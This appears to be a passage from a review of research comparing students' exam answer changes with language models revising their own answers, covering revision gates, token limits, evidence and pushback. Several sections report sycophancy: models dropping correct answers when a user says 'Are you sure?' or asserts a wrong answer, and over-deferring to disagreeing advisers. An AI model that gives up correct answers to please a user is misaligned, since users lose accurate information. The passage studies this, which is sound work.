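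Each gate was a small statistical model trained on questions with known answers. During training, it could learn which features of a first answer tended to precede a repair and which tended to precede a spoiled answer. When making its decisions, it had no access to the answer key. Its inputs included:

- how probable the model had found the words it wrote
- how strongly it preferred yes to no, or one number to another
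- whether the answer it wrote matched the one it gave the highest probability
- how long the response was and whether a length limit had cut it off
- whether the scoring script could read the final answer.

A useful gate has to produce more right answers than two simpler policies, keeping every first answer and accepting every revision. Comparing it only with the first answers would credit it with improvements that come from revising. The table shows the percentage of right answers under each policy.

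| Model and benchmark | Keep every first answer | Accept every revision | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

The gate worked best on Qwen2.5-7B. Accepting every revision would have lowered the model's score by 8.5 points, but using the gate raised it by 5.2. The gate still let through 106 harmful changes along with 276 repairs.

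Revision lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 1.1 points without the gate and raised it by 1.4 points with it. A perfect gate would have accepted all 122 of the model's repairs and none of its harmful changes, raising the score by 3.7 points, so the actual gate achieved more than a third of the possible gain. Llama-3.1-8B gained 26.2 points with its gate, but it would have gained 25.6 if every revision had been accepted.

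With the gate, Qwen3-Coder-30B's score stayed at 56.1%, and the model missed a gain of 27.6 points. This may be one of the Corr2Cause gains that came only from giving the more common answer more often. A gate that checks each first answer for signs of a mistake could easily miss such a gain, even if it is good at recognising good revisions.

Across the whole study, the gate beat both simpler policies for 19 of 25 models on BoolQ, but for only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Most of the improvements were small. Accepting every revision did the most harm on BoolQ, so the gate had more bad changes to block there.

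Zhang describes these results as exploratory. The surviving records don't always show which settings produced a gate's result, or whether the questions used to test the gate were separate from those used to train and tune it. Any overlap would make a gate look better than it is. Most of the comparisons also lack margins of error, so an advantage of a few tenths of a point means little. Qwen2.5-7B's result is large enough to be interesting, but it would need to be repeated on new questions before anyone relied on it.

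Some of the gates' success may also have come from catching unreadable answers rather than uncertain ones. On BoolQ, simple rules based only on the format of the first answer beat both policies for 15 of 23 models, while rules based only on confidence did so for 10 of 17. Zhang warns that the two sets of models differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, a gate that triggers another attempt when the first answer is unreadable can raise a score without identifying which readable answers are wrong.

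Lee tried something similar, with even smaller gains. Only when a gate predicted that an answer was right, Lee altered the model's internal activity to make it more likely to keep that answer, instead of blocking revisions. This added at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the same method would have added 6.9 and 1.5 points. The gates predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81, which is respectable but evidently left too many mistakes.

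A model may be unable to fix an answer even when it knows the answer is wrong. For Gemma's wrong trivia answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.74. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, however, its confidence predicted which changes would succeed barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52.

Kumaran and colleagues predicted successful corrections somewhat better by using the model's internal activity. A classifier trained on Gemma's activity just after its first answer had an AUROC of 0.61. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the best prediction from the model's outward behaviour. The researchers suggest using this signal to run a correction only when the model seems able to give a better answer. With an AUROC of 0.61, the classifier would rank a fixable error above an unfixable one only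 about three times in five, so relying on it would skip many corrections that would have worked.

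## What prompts a change

A second answer can improve on the first if something useful happens in between. A student may notice a misread word or remember a fact, and a model may work on the question for longer or receive a hint. But people and models also change answers just because someone expressed doubt.

### Why examinees change answers

According to *Psychometric changes on item difficulty due to item review by examinees* (Papanastasiou, 2015), Harvill and Davis listed reasons students change their answers in 1997. Students reread a question and understand it better, think of a better answer, pick up a clue from another question, or correct a careless mistake. Papanastasiou also reports that when Schwarz, McMorris and DeMers interviewed students in 1991, 45% had changed answers because they reread the question and understood it better, 31% because they rethought it, and 20% because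 they remembered more.

Those percentages show how common each reason is, not how often it led to a right answer. Changes made for some reasons should succeed more often than others. A student who marked B but meant C already has an answer in mind, so correcting the slip should succeed about as often as that student is right in general. A student who misread the question still has to know the answer to the real one, but can find the missed information by rereading the page.

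A forgotten fact may come back while the student is working on something else. Procop and colleagues cite Kim and Goetz's suggestion that marking a question for later may help students retrieve information from long-term memory. If so, the delay itself helps, and rereading the question straight away would achieve less.

A clue in a later question is different because it can tell students something they didn't know when the exam began. Suppose one question asks which heart valve lies between the left atrium and the left ventricle, and a later one mentions "the mitral valve, between the left atrium and left ventricle". Any student who connects the two can answer the first. Changing an answer because of such a clue gains the student a mark, but Wise (1996) called these changes illegitimate because they make the score a worse measure of what the student knows.

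A student who changes an answer on second thoughts alone has no new reason they can name. The closest available comparison between these changes and changes made for a specific reason comes from a 1983 study by Skinner, cited by Procop and colleagues. When students were confident about a change, it went from wrong to right 74.6% of the time, compared with 57% for all changes in the 75 pooled studies. The two figures come from different students, and a confident student hasn't necessarily found a good reason, but someone who has just spotted a slip or remembered a fact will usually feel sure of the correction.

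How much a second look can help also depends on what the student partly knows. Procop and colleagues describe a study by Best in which students in the top and middle thirds of the class tended to make their successful changes on difficult questions, while those in the bottom third made more of theirs on easy ones. Students have little to remember or reconsider on questions well beyond their ability.

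Papanastasiou's data provide weak, indirect evidence that students drew on knowledge rather than luck when they changed answers. The study covered 1,062 students who took one of three tests in research methods, circling their answers in pen. Of their changes, 42% were wrong-to-right, 17% were right-to-wrong and 41% were wrong-to-wrong. If the changes had been mostly guesses, they should have made the scores less reliable, meaning that the questions would have been less consistent in identifying strong students. Instead, reliability rose slightly on two tests, from 0.72 to 0.75 and from 0.67 to 0.69, and stayed at 0.76 on the third.

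### Whether rereading adds information

A model that re-checks its own answer gets no clues from later questions, and Tao and colleagues argue that this is why its revisions fail. The model wrote its first answer using only the question and what it had learned in training. It still has both on the second pass, so the first answer adds no new information about the right one.

In information theory, the uncertainty that remains about a right answer *Y* once someone knows the question *Q* is written *H*(*Y* | *Q*). If *A* is the model's own first answer, and the model's training is taken as given throughout, the argument says that

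*H*(*Y* | *Q*, *A*) = *H*(*Y* | *Q*)

Seeing *A* does not change the uncertainty. A search result, a calculator or a hint could reduce it, because each can provide information that wasn't in *Q* or in the model.

The equation correctly describes an ideal reasoner, who has already worked out everything that follows from the question. The number 8,633 determines its factors, for example, so *H*(*Y* | *Q*) is zero before anyone tries to find them. But a person or model still has to compute them, and a second pass can provide more computation. The large gains on satisfiability puzzles came without any new information.

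Another difficulty for the argument is that if rereading one's own answer can't help models in principle, it shouldn't help people either, since they also have no new information when they revise. Yet the online workers in the same study improved, though perhaps partly because some of them saw other people's answers.

Tao and colleagues measure what they call information gain from how often a model gives the right answer across ten runs. If the share of right answers is *p*₁ before revision and *p*₂ after it, then

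gain in bits = log₂(*p*₂ / *p*₁)

A rise from 50% to 80% is a gain of about 0.68 bits, and a fall from 80% to 50% is a loss of the same size. The researchers acknowledge that this restates the change in accuracy and is not separate evidence. This measure also isn't information in the sense of the equation above, since learning something can't leave an ideal reasoner knowing less on average. The losses on film ratings show that the models made worse use of the information they had the second time.

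They also converted each written explanation of a maths answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average embedding of several fresh attempts at the same question. After revision, all five models' explanations were closer to that average, while people's were slightly further from it. This fits the claim that a model mostly answers again instead of repairing a particular mistake. It doesn't show that answering again is harmful, because a model's typical answer may be better than one unusual attempt.

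The set-up may have made extra computation unlikely to help, because the prompts for both passes asked for one or two sentences of explanation. Unless a model reasoned at length before replying, as DeepSeek-R1 does, it could do little more reasoning in the second pass than in the first.

### Room to work out the answer

Lee had a model choose one of four options without writing any reasoning. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could respond freely before giving its final letter, up to a limit that Lee varied. The user sent the same message whether the answer was right or wrong, so it contained no information about the question.

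Qwen3-4B lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, when its replies were limited to 96 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. It gained 5.7 points on the same questions when the limit was 1,024 tokens. The table compares short and long replies for each model and set of questions. ARC is the set of science questions.

| Model and questions | Token limit | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
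|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 27.3% | 16.9% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 |

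The 1.3-point loss could be due to chance. Of the four short-reply results, only Qwen3-8B's loss is statistically reliable. The gains with long replies are reliable for all three Qwen pairs but not for OLMo-2.

Longer replies helped mainly by raising the recovery rate. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, this raised the break-even accuracy from about 59% to about 76%. The model started at 66%, so the same user message hurt it slightly with shorter replies and helped it with longer ones.

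Most of the short replies must have been incomplete, since 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies were cut off even with a limit of 256 tokens. In that run, the model corrected 46.7% of its wrong answers when it finished its reply and 19.3% when it didn't. Harder questions probably need longer replies, so the limit can't account for all of that gap. The comparison between limits avoids this problem because it uses the same questions.

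When a user doubted its answers, OLMo-2 changed them only if it could write a reply first. It opened about 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but when Lee made it give its final letter immediately, it never changed an answer.

The gains don't show that the models were good at checking their work, because their first answers involved no written reasoning and the reply to the pushback was their first chance to reason. Asking them to reason before answering might have raised their scores just as much, as a longer limit did for Qwen3-4B on competition maths. To separate the effect of checking from that of reasoning, an experimenter would have to let the model reason fully before challenging it, then see whether a further 1,024 tokens helped.

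Lee also looked inside the models for signs that correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a right one have the same cause. Lee trained a classifier to predict which wrong answers a model would change, from the model's hidden states after the pushback but before its reply, and then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. For Qwen3-4B with short replies, the classifier did better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 depending on the layer. With long replies, it did no better than chance (0.41 to 0.49).

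When the model has no time to work on the question, it seems to have a general tendency to switch answers, whether they are right or wrong. Lee found a similar result by altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity to push it towards keeping its answers. When the model answered without reasoning, this reduced its harm rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced its recovery rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change.

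### Telling a model that it is wrong

Tao and colleagues told models whether each first answer was right or wrong, which gave the models a little real information. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat guessing among the remaining options.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for the four models other than DeepSeek-R1. The last column is calculated from the first-answer scores. It shows what each model would have scored if it had kept every answer it was told was right and guessed among the other three options whenever it was told its answer was wrong.

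| | First answer | Ordinary revision | Told right or wrong | Keep or guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 79.1 | 86.5 | 86.7 |

The information helped all four models, but each would have scored at least as well by following a rule that requires no understanding of mathematics. Claude corrected its wrong answers more often than guessing would have, but it more than lost that advantage by changing some answers it had just been told were right.

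Mistral and Llama corrected about half as many errors as guessing would have. Tao and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence in a wrong answer can outweigh being told that the answer is wrong. A model may also switch to the next most plausible wrong option. The wrong lines of reasoning in this task belong to other answers to the same question, so some of them probably look convincing.

Qwen3-4B's recovery rate of 43.2% after bare pushback is higher than any model's in this test, even though the user's message contained no new information. This is hardly a fair comparison, because the questions were different and Qwen3-4B gave its first answers without reasoning. Still, it suggests that telling a model its answer is wrong has limited use if the model can't work out a better one.

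### Evidence and an earlier mistake

More specific information can help much more. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested models on difficult research questions they had answered wrongly from memory. They put each model's wrong answer back into a conversation and varied what else the model could see. In one experiment, two models that could search a collection of documents received either a passage that settled the question or one that didn't. The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron.

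That experiment had only 25 questions for one model and 26 for the other, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain, but they are much larger than most gains from self-correction. The models did less well at finding the evidence themselves. When Pagadala and colleagues placed the right page at the top of the search results, the models often didn't open it. Nemotron sometimes failed even when it had the passage, because in 19 of 51 attempts it used up its searches without answering.

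A larger experiment used four models and 709 questions, and gave the models text but no search tools. The figures below show how often an answer repeated the earlier mistake, excluding cases where the model declined or gave no clear answer. The earlier answer in the conversation was worded as an unsure guess in the "hedged" cases and as a plain statement in the "confident" ones.

| Text supplied | Hedged | Confident |
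|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 95.2% |
| On the topic, from irrelevant documents | 58.6% | 81.8% |
| From relevant documents, without the answer itself | 29.5% | 53.2% |

Better evidence made the models less likely to repeat the mistake, but a confident tone made them more likely to, even though it added no evidence. Even when the supplied text contained the right answer, an earlier confident mistake lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points. When a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 12.6. When gpt-oss-120b lost a right answer this way, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the user's claim.

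### Doubt without a reason

Challenging a chatbot's answers became a standard way to test it in 2023. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues challenged models with questions such as "Are you sure?" According to Lee, they found that the models often abandoned right answers and that the wording of the challenge mattered. In the same year, Sharma and colleagues linked this behaviour, known as sycophancy, to training that rewards responses people prefer. Lee points out that most such studies counted only the right answers that models abandoned. By that measure, a model that also corrected many wrong answers would have scored no better than one that corrected none.

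Zhang compared five instructions for re-checking an answer. Eleven models each answered questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and then reviewed those same answers under each instruction. The neutral instruction asked the model to check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others encouraged the model more strongly to keep its answer, and the last two encouraged it to switch if its earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

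Average accuracy fell under all five. The models changed more answers when the encouragement to switch was more forceful, and harmful changes increased more than helpful ones. This is what one would expect if pressure makes a model more likely to change any answer without making it better at identifying wrong ones.

The neutral instruction did better than the two that favoured staying, which is odd because a model that always stayed would lose nothing. Perhaps the models still changed some right answers under those two instructions, or gave more answers that the scoring script couldn't read. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so the order of the milder instructions may be due to chance. The neutral instruction also leans towards staying, so the experiment lacks a truly neutral one.

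An instruction may also have no effect. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, which is close to the best advice for students. With 96-token replies, the model's harm rate went from 7.9% to 7.3% and its recovery rate from 13.4% to 14.2%, differences too small to matter. The model can hardly follow the advice when its replies leave no room to look for a reason.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

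Models can seem too reluctant to change their answers in one experiment and too willing in another. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) produced both patterns in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller version of the Gemma model later used in the trivia experiment. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city. On the second turn, it saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place, along with advice supposedly from another language model and that model's stated accuracy. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

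Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 32.5% when it couldn't. When it could see its first answer and the adviser gave no answer, it never changed. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma treated its own answer as evidence that the answer was correct, although by the argument from information theory it should have gained no information from seeing it.

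In a much easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and the right one only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw and could usually reject an obvious mistake presented as its own.

Advice that disagreed had the opposite effect. To judge whether Gemma reacted too strongly, the researchers compared it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. If *p* is the confidence in the first answer and *s* is the accuracy of an adviser who prefers the other option, then

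new confidence = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*)

If someone is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, their confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. The first answer is still more likely to be correct. In general, switching is right only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the person's initial confidence.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the formula. In the example, a drop of that size would take Gemma's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and Gemma would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by almost exactly the right amount.

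The table shows the confidence below which Gemma usually gave in to an adviser who disagreed.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Bayes' rule | Gemma, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually followed an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question unless its own confidence was above 77%, even though it was told in the prompt that 50% was random chance. Its first answer was hidden, so it may not have detected that it was changing its answer. But Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma also overreacted to advice when it could see its first answer, by a factor of about two after they allowed for the confidence boost from seeing it.

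GPT-4o behaved similarly. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it was shown, although the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. Whether a model seems stubborn or easily swayed can therefore depend on whether the second prompt expresses disagreement. Asking a model to "find problems" with an answer may have a similar effect to disagreeing with it.

### Telling students to change more answers

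Teachers can put a milder version of this pressure on students by telling them that changing answers usually helps. In the four experiments already described, Sutton's students and the informed students in Munich changed more answers, but students in the other two experiments did not. In one of those two, by Foote and Belinky, instruction changed students' attitudes but not their behavior, according to Bauer and colleagues.

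The disagreement may come partly from differences in how strong the instruction was. Sutton's dissertation describes trying to change students' beliefs through consultation, which sounds more intensive than an announcement before an exam. The Munich students heard only a short message, but having to record every change would have kept it in their minds.

Small samples could explain the rest. The Munich advice raised the number of changes by about half a standard deviation. An experiment needs roughly 64 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Bauer and colleagues had about 40. If the earlier studies were no larger, some would have missed a real effect by chance.

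The Munich students responded better to encouragement than Zhang's models did. Each extra change gained them about 0.6 marks, by a very rough estimate, which doesn't suggest they were careless. The advice applied only to answers they doubted after careful reconsideration, so the students still chose which answers to change. They also had more room to improve, because they started with a larger share of wrong answers than most models in Zhang's main BoolQ results.

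### Changing an answer more than once

A third look at a question usually adds much less than a second. In Munich, most changes after the first went from one wrong option to another. Bauer and colleagues counted 27 questions on which an answer was changed more than once, and their averages imply a total gain of about two marks from the further changes. That is less than 0.1 marks per change, compared with about 0.3 for first changes.

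Bauer and colleagues conclude that students who changed an answer more than once were mostly guessing. A student who has spotted a slip or remembered a fact can fix the answer with one change, so repeated changes happen mainly on questions that students can't answer. The poor results therefore don't show that changing an answer twice is a mistake in itself. A student who makes a bad change and then notices a misread word should still change the answer again.

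Models' gains also faded after the first revision in the five-pass maths experiment by Tao and colleagues, which used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. This happened whether the model kept revising its own answer, saw two answers it had produced independently, or saw an answer from the other model.

Seeing another model's answer helped only when the other model was stronger, and then only once. GPT-4o could gain from seeing DeepSeek-R1's answer, but DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from seeing GPT-4o's. This was true even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions. Tao and colleagues recommend using further computation for fresh answers or an outside check instead of more rounds of revision.
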